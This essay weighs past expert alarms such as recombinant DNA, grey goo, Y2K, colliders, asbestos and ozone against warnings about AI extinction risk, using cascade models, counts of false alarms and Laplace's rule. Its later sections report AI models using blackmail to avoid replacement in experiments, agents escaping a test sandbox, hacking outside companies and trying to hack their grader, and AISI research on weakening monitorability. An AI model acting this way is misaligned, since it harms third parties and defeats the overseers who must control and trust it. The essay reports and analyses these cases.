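| Case | First warning among insiders | First expert publication | First mass coverage | Who amplified it | Did experts speak before the press? |
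|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Pollack's call to Berg, June 1971 | Singer and Söll's letter, 1973 | By the Asilomar conference, February 1975 | Cambridge's mayor, members of Congress, activist scientists | Yes |
| Grey goo | Dyson's lecture, 1972 | Drexler's book, 1986 | Reports of Joy's essay, spring 2000 | Joy, Crichton, the ETC Group, British newspapers | Very few did |
| Y2K | Bemer's lobbying, from 1960 | Bemer's article, 1971 | By 1998 | De Jager, Yardeni, consultants, governments | Yes, by decades |
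| Colliders | Not known | Hut and Rees's calculation, 1983 | *Sunday Times*, July 1999 | Wagner and, without meaning to, Wilczek | Yes, but to reassure |

The table shows why a whole wave of alarm shouldn't get credit for the foresight of the first person to raise it. Bemer correctly warned in the 1970s that programs with two-digit years might fail. The false claim that the world economy would stop came much later, from other people. With grey goo, nearly everyone who raised the alarm after 1986 was repeating Drexler. It makes sense to date each claim separately and ask who reached it independently.

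### Signs that a wave carries new information

If imitation, social pressure and publicity can all produce a wave of alarm over a harmless technology, an outsider needs ways to recognise the warnings that they did not produce. The models and the four cases suggest these:

- The speaker gave the warning before the subject was in the news.
- Different speakers give different reasons, and say enough about them for others to check.
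- The warning costs the speaker something, such as money, a research programme or the goodwill of colleagues.
- The speaker has changed their mind and can name the evidence that changed it.

Each sign addresses a particular worry. A person who spoke before the coverage began cannot have been copying it. Detailed reasons let others see private evidence, which stops a cascade from going wrong. Someone who gives something up by raising the alarm is less likely to be going along with the crowd or drumming up business. The biologists who halted their own experiments in 1974 clearly made such a sacrifice, but many Y2K consultants earned more the more frightened their clients became. When people change their minds because of stated evidence, others can check whether the evidence justifies the change. Willingness to change back, as Berg did in his unpublished draft of 1978, is a further good sign.

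The recombinant DNA alarm shows all four signs of an informative warning, yet the epidemic that Pollack feared would very probably never have happened. The biologists weren't copying one another, but few had studied infectious disease, so they were liable to make the same error. The 98 per cent accuracy of a secret vote by 25 people depends on their errors being unrelated. If there is a one-in-five chance that a shared blind spot will mislead the whole field, the vote can be right no more than about 80 per cent of the time, however many people take part.

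### Hinton, Bengio and the long lists

Most of the 2023 signatures show few of these signs. They came after ChatGPT had made AI front-page news, they endorsed a text somebody else had written, and the signatories gave up little by signing. The heads of AI companies might even have gained from a statement that made their products sound powerful. The signatories may have been sincere, but an outsider could learn little from each additional name.

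Some experts were worried before 2023. Stuart Russell had been warning about uncontrollable AI for years. AI Impacts ran an anonymous survey of machine-learning researchers in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 per cent. Most of those invited did not reply, and those who did may have been more worried than the rest. Still, a fair number of researchers evidently held such fears in private, which supports the idea that the 2023 warnings came partly from people voicing concerns they already had.

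Hinton and Bengio are the most interesting cases because both changed their minds. Hinton gave a technical reason in interviews after he left Google. Copies of a digital network can each learn from different data and then share everything they learned almost at once, which human brains cannot do. He had come to think this might make digital intelligence better than biological intelligence, and recent models had persuaded him that such intelligence could arrive much sooner than he had expected. Other researchers can assess that argument without relying on his reputation. His departure is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks, since he was 75 and could afford to leave, but his willingness to cast doubt on the value of his life's work also suggests he was sincere.

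Bengio wrote on his blog in August 2023 that he had known the arguments for years, partly from Russell's work, but had not taken them very seriously until he saw what ChatGPT and its successor could do. He also described how hard it is for a researcher to accept that work he has always thought of as good for society might be harmful. His account suggests that social and emotional pressure had inclined him towards calm. The Future of Life Institute consulted him, among others, before it wrote the pause letter, so he can hardly have been following the other signatories.

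However, both men were reacting to much the same evidence and have been close colleagues for decades, so their conclusions are not independent. The new evidence was also mainly about how soon machines might match human abilities, and much less about whether such machines would turn against people or escape their control. On that second question, both men relied largely on arguments that others had been making and disputing for years.

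## Counts of past warnings and the choice of cases

Someone who cannot judge whether machines might turn against people can still count how often past warnings of disaster proved right. The count is only as reliable as the choice of cases, and most people who list past scares choose them after learning how they ended.

### Why old scares look silly

In 2023, Ng cited the website Pessimists Archive, a collection of old newspaper clippings about fears of new technology. The people who run it hope the clippings will make the public less afraid of new inventions, and their backers want to defend technological progress. Andreessen wrote that the collection makes the pattern of panics vividly clear. Ng praised it for documenting alarm over many "beneficial innovations", such as bicycles and radio. If editors collect only warnings about things that turned out well, every warning in the collection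 will be wrong, and adding more clippings chosen in the same way would not help anyone estimate how often warnings come true.

When a warning comes true, people stop thinking of it as a scare and remember the disaster, or the law that followed. They associate asbestos with lung disease and lawsuits, not with the factory inspector who complained about the dust in 1898.

The bias is complete for warnings of human extinction, because if one came true, nobody would be left to list it. A perfect record of failed extinction warnings is therefore much weaker evidence against new ones than it seems, for the same reason that our survival is weak evidence about the likelihood of vacuum decay.

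A technology can succeed even when its critics are right about its harms, as cigarettes and leaded petrol did, but some writers treat success as a sign that the critics were wrong. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* goes back to de Strata, a fifteenth-century monk and scribe who hated the printing press, and finds similar complaints about television, the internet and smartphones. Such complaints have mostly failed to stop a technology from spreading, which is useful evidence about whether opposition to AI will succeed. But de Strata was right to fear for his livelihood, because printers did put scribes out of work.

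Other warnings now famous as failures were right about much of what followed. The blog post *the doomers were right*, by algon33, lists the usual examples, including the fears that coffee shops would destroy the social order and that machines would put textile workers out of work. Power looms did ruin the hand weavers, and kings who thought that people plotted in coffee houses were often correct. We count these warnings as mistakes because many of us are glad of the results.

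### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The most thorough count of past warnings began with a gap in a 2001 report by the European Environment Agency, an EU body. The report collected case studies of dangers that authorities had ignored despite early warnings. Its editors had also asked industry representatives for cases in which authorities took precautions against a danger that did not exist, but received no suitable examples.

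Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) looked for such cases in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Hansen and Tickner updated the work for the agency's second volume in 2013. Their update, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, describes how they searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 alleged false alarms, mostly from a handful of books on exaggerated fears.

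They accepted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if it met two conditions. Authorities must have acted to reduce a suspected risk, and later evidence must have given at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. They relied on reviews by international scientific bodies where these existed, then on national reviews, and then on journal articles. Their table of all 88 cases gives these totals:

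| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| People raised an alarm but authorities did not regulate | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
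| False positive | 4 | Swine flu vaccination in 1976 |

The other three false positives were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, long delays in approving irradiated food, and an American decision to plant extra maize in case a blight returned. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false positives are "few and far between" and that fear of them is misplaced.

The figure of four is correct under their definition, but it is not a count of false alarms in the ordinary sense. The alarm over a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine was false, and it caused vaccination rates in Britain to fall. A study had suggested a link, but 10 of its 12 authors later withdrew their support for it, and large studies found none. The four exclude this case because health agencies never stopped recommending the vaccine.

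The definition also makes harmlessness much harder to establish than danger. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category for things that probably do not cause cancer in humans. Under such a demanding standard, many harmless things will stay on the disputed list for decades.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox raised a more basic objection in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007). He welcomed the idea of the count but disputed the reasons for calling risks real. In some cases the researchers had treated a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements, or a statistical association as a proven cause. In another they had counted a company's contamination of its own product as a reason. Cox argued that such criteria could make even a nonexistent risk look real. The researchers published a reply, and Hansen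 and Tickner later accepted that others might sort some cases differently, though they remained confident that genuine false positives were rare.

The share of false alarms depends heavily on these choices. Four cases out of 88 is less than 5 per cent. Adding the 11 alarms that led to no regulation gives 15, or 17 per cent. That is too many, because one of the 11, the Dalkon Shield contraceptive device, injured many women. If all 32 disputed risks also turned out to be harmless, the total would be 47, or 53 per cent.

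The 88 cases cannot show what share of all warnings are false, even if every case is sorted correctly, because Hansen and Tickner began with warnings that somebody had already dismissed. They measured how often such dismissals are wrong. By their count, nearly a third of the supposed false alarms were about real risks, including global warming and the effect of second-hand smoke on the lungs. Cox's objections might remove some cases from that third, but probably not those two. These mistaken dismissals are a good reason to check any list of failed warnings before relying on it.

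### The epidemic that did not return

Of the four false positives, the swine flu episode most closely resembles a wave of alarm among experts. In January 1976 twelve soldiers fell ill at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. The outbreak also fitted two theories about the timing of epidemics. One held that major epidemics came every 11 years, which made the next one due in 1977, and the other held that deadly strains returned after 60 or 70 years.

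In March President Ford called in the country's leading specialists, who voted unanimously to vaccinate everyone. Many felt he had already decided. An adviser had earlier suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the advisory committee's minutes record no real discussion of the idea. When British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four developed minor symptoms and none became seriously ill.

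About 40 million Americans had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme in December. The vaccine appeared to cause a rare nerve disease in roughly one recipient in every 100,000 to 200,000, and the epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner still doubt that the decision to vaccinate was unreasonable given what scientists knew then, since a returning virus could have killed millions. But the specialists' unanimous vote was weaker evidence than it looked, because they relied on the same few theories about flu cycles and voted openly in front of a president who seemed to want a particular answer.

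### Asbestos and the ozone layer

The European Environment Agency's first volume has the opposite bias, since it consists of warnings that people should have heeded. According to the agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the volume's editors asked in particular when the first credible scientific warning came in each case and what the authorities then did or failed to do.

Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported the harmful effects of asbestos dust in 1898. A government survey confirmed in 1930 that the dust scarred workers' lungs, and in 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll showed that heavily exposed workers had a much higher risk of lung cancer. The European Union agreed on a general ban in 1999, a century after Deane's report.

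The ozone warning began in 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up to the stratosphere, break apart and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet observed any such loss. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of the gases. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cite a United Nations estimate that acting on CFCs prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract. These figures depend on assumptions about what would have happened without the treaty, so they are less certain than the observed ozone hole.

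A warning can therefore be right even if it is based on theory and no one has yet seen the harm. Both cases also show the danger of judging a warning too early. A sceptic who checked on Deane's warning in 1925 would have found no official confirmation, and might have put it on a list of failed scares. The most recent entries on any such list are the least reliable, because the harm has had less time to appear.

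### Coffee and AI

Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who does not share Hinton's and Bengio's fears, has compared worries about AI with old worries about coffee. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in 2024 that this argument amounts to saying that AI will not cause a disaster because people once worried about something else that did not happen. But people have also worried about things that did happen.

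Alexander looked for a better version of the argument and considered two. The first is a plea for humility, but a single failed warning refutes only someone who is completely certain of disaster, and few people are. The second is a reminder that many other panics came to nothing. This version needs evidence that needless panics are more common than neglected dangers, and examples of neglected dangers, such as tobacco and lead in petrol, are also easy to think of.

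He also considered whether the coffee story might count as one small piece of evidence among many. That depends on how the speaker found it. A case drawn at random from all past warnings would provide a little evidence, but one found by searching for failed warnings provides almost none, because everyone already knew that at least one warning had failed.

Alexander admitted that his own side argues the same way. Stuart Russell, for example, likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed useful atomic energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. One expert's mistake about physics does not show that superhuman AI is possible, just as mistaken fears about coffee do not show that AI is safe.

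### Panic as a habit

The best answer to Alexander is that past scares can be useful evidence even if they aren't a random sample. They may show that people tend to raise the alarm whether or not there is any danger, in which case the likelihood ratio of a new wave would be close to 1.

Several writers have described such a habit. An account published by the Genetic Literacy Project calls it the "Tech Panic Cycle", in which fears rise, the press loses interest without correcting its earlier stories, and the alarmists move on to the next invention. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, Adam Thierer and Taylor Barkley apply the idea to AI in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (2024).

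The psychologist Amy Orben, in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), studied the recurring worry that new media harm the young, from novels and radio to smartphones. Politicians ask scientists to reassure the public or confirm its fears. The scientists have no theory that carries over from the previous technology, so they start from nothing, and a newer device arrives before they have an answer. Orben's complaint is that this research is slow and inefficient. Sceptics can cite her paper to show that such panics recur, but if researchers seldom reach an answer in time, a panic that has faded was not necessarily groundless.

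The boldest version appears in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), where Ben Landau-Taylor argues that people in the West have expected technology to destroy civilisation ever since the First World War. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin predicted that bombing from the air would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Later generations feared radioactive fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, nuclear winter and global warming, and now many fear AI.

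Landau-Taylor thinks these fears develop in much the same way. Serious thinkers describe something that could destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their logic is usually sound. Some of them then paint a vivid picture of it happening within a decade or two, on looser assumptions that they carefully label. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the picture and leave out the labels. After 20 or 30 years most people lose interest, though no one has refuted the original argument. He gives the forecast *AI 2027* as a recent example. *AI 2027* needed an added note to explain that 2027 was its single most likely year for human-level AI, and that its forecasters' median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032.

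Landau-Taylor finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse during the Industrial Revolution, or when trains and electric light arrived. This contradicts a popular sceptical argument, made by Andreessen, that every important new technology sets off a panic. Victorian intellectuals did worry that coal would run out and industry would collapse, but the public took little notice. Some Victorian doctors thought that railway travel could drive passengers mad, a much smaller fear than the end of civilisation. The list of comparable warnings is therefore much shorter than the clippings suggest, and it covers about a century.

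Several items on that shorter list are not clear failures. Landau-Taylor himself explains that wealthy countries solved the pollution problem by requiring factories to install filters and treat their waste, and that industry replaced CFCs. Those harms were at least partly averted, even if the more lurid predictions were wrong. The war Baldwin warned of did come, and by Palladium's figures it killed about 7 per cent of Europe's population, although civilisation survived. Nobody has fought a large nuclear war, so the predictions about its aftermath remain untested. The clearest failure is the biologist Paul Ehrlich's forecast, because he predicted mass starvation in the 1970s and it did not happen then.

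The stages also don't distinguish true warnings from false ones. The ozone warning was true, and it too began with chemists describing a mechanism, which the press reported and campaigners simplified. James Lewis's explanation at CSIS, that frightening stories win a larger audience in the competition for attention, doesn't distinguish them either, because true stories can also be frightening.

The answer to Alexander still gives a reason to put less weight on the size and volume of an alarm, but nothing more. Landau-Taylor accepts this limit. He writes that each prediction deserves to be assessed on its technical merits, and asks only that people insist on a complete argument instead of filling its gaps with graphs and famous names.

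### Four cases and Laplace's rule

The comparison is fairer if it counts only warnings that many relevant experts supported. Will Petillo does this informally in a section of *Memetic Judo #1*. He notes that most doomsday claims have been religious and that only a small minority had the backing of many relevant experts. Within that minority, he counts fears of overpopulation as false, though not really a doomsday prediction, and the ozone warning as true but averted. This group is more relevant than the newspaper clippings, but it is so small that a single disputed case can change the result.

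An old formula shows how much. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how probable an event is when we know only how often it has happened so far. Let *q* be the unknown share of warnings that are about a real danger, and suppose that at the start every value of *q* from 0 to 1 is equally probable. The chance of four false alarms in a row is (1 − *q*)^4. Averaging over all the possible values of *q*, the chance that the next warning is real is

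∫*q*(1 − *q*)^4 d*q* ÷ ∫(1 − *q*)^4 d*q* = 1/30 ÷ 1/5 = 1/6

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. In general, after *n* warnings of which *s* were real, the chance is

(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

So even if recombinant DNA, grey goo, Y2K and the colliders were all false alarms, the rule still leaves about a 17 per cent chance that the next warning is about a real danger. Other ways of counting give very different answers:

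| Cases counted | Real dangers | False alarms | Chance that the next is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four scares, all false | 0 | 4 | 1/6, or 17% |
| The same, leaving out grey goo as untested | 0 | 3 | 1/5, or 20% |
| The four scares, with Y2K as averted harm | 1 | 3 | 2/6, or 33% |
| The four scares, all false, plus asbestos and ozone | 2 | 4 | 3/8, or 38% |
| The same six, with Y2K as averted harm | 3 | 3 | 4/8, or 50% |
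| A hundred scares chosen because they failed | 0 | 100 | 1/102, or 1% |
| Hansen and Tickner's real risks and false positives | 28 | 4 | 29/34, or 85% |

Y2K is hard to classify because programmers fixed so much before the date arrived, and changing its classification moves the result from 17 to 33 per cent. The last two rows are deliberately absurd. They apply the same formula to lists compiled for other purposes, and the results range from near zero to near certainty.

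The rule has a built-in assumption of its own. Adding 1 to the top and 2 to the bottom is equivalent to having already seen one real danger and one false alarm, so before any evidence comes in, the rule puts the chance at 50 per cent. Few people would start there for a warning of global catastrophe. Someone who began at 5 per cent, and held that view about as firmly as if they had seen 20 earlier cases with one real danger among them, would get

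1 ÷ (20 + 4) ≈ 4 per cent

after four false alarms. Adding asbestos and ozone would raise it to 3 ÷ 26, or about 12 per cent. The four scares on their own barely change this person's mind.

These cases are not a fair sample either. Commentators brought them up in 2023 largely because people remember them as scares, and asbestos and ozone are on the longer list because people know those warnings were right. A proper estimate would need a list of expert warnings drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out.

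A warning counts as "real" in these calculations if there was a serious danger behind it. Asbestos, for example, has killed a great many people without threatening the species. A one-in-six chance that the next alarm is about something real therefore should not be read as a one-in-six chance of extinction.

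## How far the four cases resemble AI in 2023

Laplace's rule treats past alarms as interchangeable, so a feared epidemic counts for exactly as much as a fault in payroll software. Anyone who wants to know which alarm is the best guide to AI has to compare the details of each case at the height of the worry:

| | Recombinant DNA | Grey goo | Y2K | Colliders | AI in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
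| Did those who warned work on the technology? | Yes | Mostly not | Many did | Very few did | Many did |
| Did it exist? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not the most feared systems |
| Could anyone test the danger safely? | Largely, in mice | No | Yes, by setting clocks forward | No, but cosmic rays had caused similar collisions | Only in existing models |
| Would a date settle it? | No | No | Yes | Only for a quick disaster | No |
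| What did those who warned stand to gain or lose? | They lost months of research | Publicity, with little to lose | Consultants gained fees | Little either way | Disputed |
| What probabilities did people state? | None | None for the disaster itself | 70% for a severe recession | Upper limits such as 2 in 100 million | Survey medians of 5 to 10% for an outcome as bad as extinction |

Many of the people who warned about AI in 2023 had helped to build it, just as the biologists of 1974 had helped to build the technology they warned about. The biologists were mistaken about infectious disease, and specialists in that subject were able to correct them at Falmouth in 1977. AI has no similar neighbouring field because, as AI Impacts notes, nobody has ever dealt with an intelligence more capable than all humans. If Hinton and Bengio shared a mistaken assumption, it is hard to say who could have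 pointed it out.

Whether the technology existed depends on what people were afraid of. GPT-4 was on sale in 2023, but hardly anyone who signed the extinction statement can have expected GPT-4 itself to kill everyone. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed it, and three years later he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of serious deception or cyberattacks. Slowing down to study their dangers, in his view, would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. If he is right, AI in 2023 resembled mirror bacteria, which nobody has made yet, more than it resembled the flasks of *E. coli* in 1974.

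The comparison on testing is the least reassuring. The biologists could make their test far harsher than any likely accident, whereas AI researchers cannot test a model much stronger than any they have built. GPT-4's good behaviour therefore put no upper limit on the risk from its successors.

Tests of AI can also cause harm themselves. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests new models, reported that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had taken sustained action against real people in a few runs of a cybersecurity test, though this was not part of their task. The institute had given the agents internet access to match what a real attacker would have. After these incidents, it paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed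 most of its testing about a month later, with tighter controls on internet access and staff monitoring the tests as they ran.

### Biologists who stopped and companies that did not

The biologists got the halt they asked for in 1974, but the people who signed the March 2023 pause letter did not get the six months they asked for. That December, AI Impacts observed that no moratorium seemed to have happened and that Google had announced its most capable model two weeks earlier. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, founded an AI company within months of signing.

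According to *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* in Harvard International Review, the main difference between the Asilomar biologists and AI developers is where they work. Most of the biologists were at universities and collaborated with one another. They depended heavily on one public agency, which could enforce its rules by withholding grants. Most AI developers work for private companies that guard their methods. OpenAI, for example, would not describe how it had trained GPT-4, citing competition as one reason.

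Suppose two such companies must each choose between slowing down and racing. If one slows down, the other can win the market by racing. If one races, the other would lose the market by slowing down and make the world hardly any safer. So each races, although both might prefer that both slow down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the AI companies. The biologists faced only a mild version of it, because a laboratory that cheated might have got a result first but would have had trouble publishing it.

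Critics often infer from AI companies' behaviour that the companies' leaders do not believe their own warnings. The dilemma weakens that inference, because sincere and insincere companies would both keep developing AI. It equally weakens the inference that people who signed the extinction statement believed it, since signing did not oblige anyone to stop.

The contrast is odder given what the two groups believed about the risks. Berg said in 2015 that the members of the committee that called for the 1974 halt had thought the experiments "probably had little or no risk", but that nobody could say the risk was zero. AI research carried on even though at least half of the researchers who answered the 2022 survey put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5 per cent or more.

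Some scholars think Asilomar would be a bad model for AI even if companies could follow it. The Future of Life Institute had already held an invitation-only meeting there in January 2017, which produced 23 voluntary principles for AI. Blue and Hogan (2024) point out in *Getting democracy wrong* that the original order was reversed. The biologists halted their work first, to give themselves time to agree on rules, whereas the institute published its principles six years before it asked for a pause, by which time companies were competing to sell AI.

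Blue and Hogan's main objection is that such meetings let the people who build a technology decide which of its dangers can be discussed, and leave the public and regulators to react. Some of the biologists had developed similar doubts. Many organisers of the 1975 conference attended a follow-up in 2000, where the participants agreed that the model no longer suited biotechnology, partly because commercial money had given researchers conflicts of interest. Far more money was at stake in AI in 2023.

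This is a criticism of who makes the rules, and it could be correct whether or not AI is dangerous. Blue and Hogan also argue that the institute used its meeting to promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority today. That may explain why the institute raised extinction, but it has no bearing on how likely extinction is. The invitation list does affect the quality of the evidence, because it can leave out the people most likely to notice a mistake.

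### A technology that arrived

Grey goo is the natural precedent for anyone who thinks that dangerous AI will never be built. That position was respectable in 2023, since the feared systems were still hypothetical. It is much harder to hold now because AI has advanced a long way in three years, whereas nobody has built an assembler. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Axios reports that by June the company's models were writing more than 80 per cent of its code.

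Many of those who sounded the two alarms still relied on a few authors. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, recalls that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* packaged arguments that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others had been making for years, and briefly alarmed Musk and Bill Gates. Joy and Crichton similarly borrowed from Drexler. But the fear of AI predates all of these writers' work. In 1951 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, wrote that if intelligent machines were possible, people should expect them to take control at some stage.

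Ben Goertzel has worked for decades on AI with human-level general ability and thinks it is close, but he considers the thesis that it would kill everyone "extremely incorrect". Drexler similarly went on expecting molecular manufacturing long after he had stopped worrying much about runaway "grey goo" accidents. Capable AI has arrived roughly as the 2023 signatories feared, so their forecast of the technology was largely right, but the claim that it would run out of control needs separate evidence.

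### A fault that nobody can find

A programmer can find a two-digit year in the code, explain what it will do, correct it, and set the clock forward to test the repair. Nobody can do this for an AI system that might deceive its users, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training rather than from a faulty line of code. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) states that developers still cannot guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. The paper's tests, run at the AI Security Institute, indicate that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

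Noonan's phrase for AI, "Y2K, only real", leaves out the most useful thing about Y2K, which is that people knew what to do. For the same reason, the quiet New Year of 2000 offers little comfort about AI. If the repairs prevented trouble then, someone would have to identify the equivalent repair for AI.

The incentives also differ. Y2K managers risked little by doing too much. An AI company that stopped training for six months in 2023 would have immediately lost ground to its rivals, and no one would have thanked it if the technology had proved harmless. Fear of blame may have made it easier to sign a statement, since signing required little, but it is very unlikely to have led the companies to take too many precautions.

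### One in twenty and two in 100 million

Collider physicists and AI researchers both gave figures for the chance of the world ending, and the AI researchers' figure was far higher. Dar and colleagues calculated that the chance of a disaster at RHIC was at most 2 in 100 million. The AI researchers' 5 per cent is 2.5 million times that limit. Kent's method multiplies the chance by the number of people alive to get expected deaths. It gives at most 120 for RHIC and, with today's population of 8 billion, 400 million for AI.

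However, these are different kinds of number. The physicists' figure is an upper bound on the risk, and anyone who thinks the true risk is higher has to explain why the stars have survived. The 5 per cent is the median answer in a survey, and no observation rules out a figure ten times higher or a thousand times lower. AI Impacts collected some individual estimates in 2023. Two researchers who call themselves AI optimists put the chance of a catastrophic takeover at roughly 1 per cent. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, put the total risk of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, and Yudkowsky thought a powerful AI built with current methods was "roughly certain to kill everybody". Most of these people must be badly wrong, but no agreed calculation exists to determine which.

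AI researchers have also not settled how much risk would be acceptable. Compton's limit for the atomic bomb was three in a million, at a time when he feared a Nazi victory. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that his own limit for AI might be as high as 2 per cent, if the reward were the answers to humanity's greatest questions. AI Impacts calculates that a 2 per cent risk amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and found few other attempts to set a limit. Either AI researchers' estimates of the risk are far too high, or the field was running a risk that no earlier group of scientists is known to have accepted.

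The lack of a bound on the risk from AI is not evidence of danger. Physicists could bound the risk from colliders because the Moon and white dwarfs had survived similar collisions in nature, and there happens to be no natural equivalent for artificial minds. But without such a bound, nobody can dismiss the AI warnings in the way that physicists could dismiss the warnings about strangelets.

### The alarm in 2025 and 2026

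The warnings continued in 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The Center for AI Safety reported that more than 50,000 people had signed the statement, including five Nobel laureates.

By 2025 researchers had begun to test some of the fears directly. In June of that year Anthropic published experiments in which 16 AI models from several companies worked for a fictional firm. Some used blackmail when they learned the firm planned to replace them. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, so the results showed that a model could behave this way but not how often it would.

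In July 2026 it happened with real companies. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Amodei adds that they attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them.

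A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,200 by the next day. The signatories warned that AI was starting to automate AI research, and that progress might become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They also described the prisoner's dilemma, writing that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone (reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

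Their request was milder than the one in 2023, since they did not ask for a pause. As Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they wanted the American government to help build tools for slowing down in case that becomes necessary. The Decoder notes that they disagree among themselves, so a signature revealed little about what each person believed, as with the one-sentence statement of May 2023. The important change was that the companies' own staff and several of their leaders were now among those asking for a way to slow down. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

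In early September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his view that the companies' safety work, which he did not call fake, could not withstand the competitive pressure, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

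Coxon's post had 159 million views, although earlier resignations over safety had drawn little notice. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack and AI's breakthroughs in mathematics had made people more receptive to such warnings, and that "fear sells". If so, the post drew a large reaction more because its audience had changed than because it contained anything new.

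Amodei published his first essay on 12 September, calling for a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours. On 29 September, they signed a voluntary accord at the White House. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "I think this is becoming a panic." Andreessen had said much the same in 2023.

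### Amodei's proposals and the objections

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law for the companies that build the most advanced models. They would have to assess the risks of each new model, submit it to outside testing and let independent evaluators work on their premises with roughly an employee's access. They would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one. The government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei still opposed a general pause, partly because he feared authoritarian states would take the lead.

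Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favor large companies because smaller rivals cannot afford to follow them. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his point that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs but the makers of small custom models cannot. The waiting period, at least, would not affect those makers, because it covers only advanced models that are much stronger than earlier ones.

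*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) describes an alternative that Sacks had offered in September. The companies could slow down without asking for anything in return, and product liability law could discipline those that did harm. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that obeying a new law should not protect a company from being sued, and that states should be free to set stricter rules. Liability also works poorly against extinction, the harm that people feared in 2023, because nobody would be left to sue.

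Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which would require an agreement with China. His group of forecasters would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. They estimate that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. This estimate comes from their own model, and they acknowledge that it is very uncertain.

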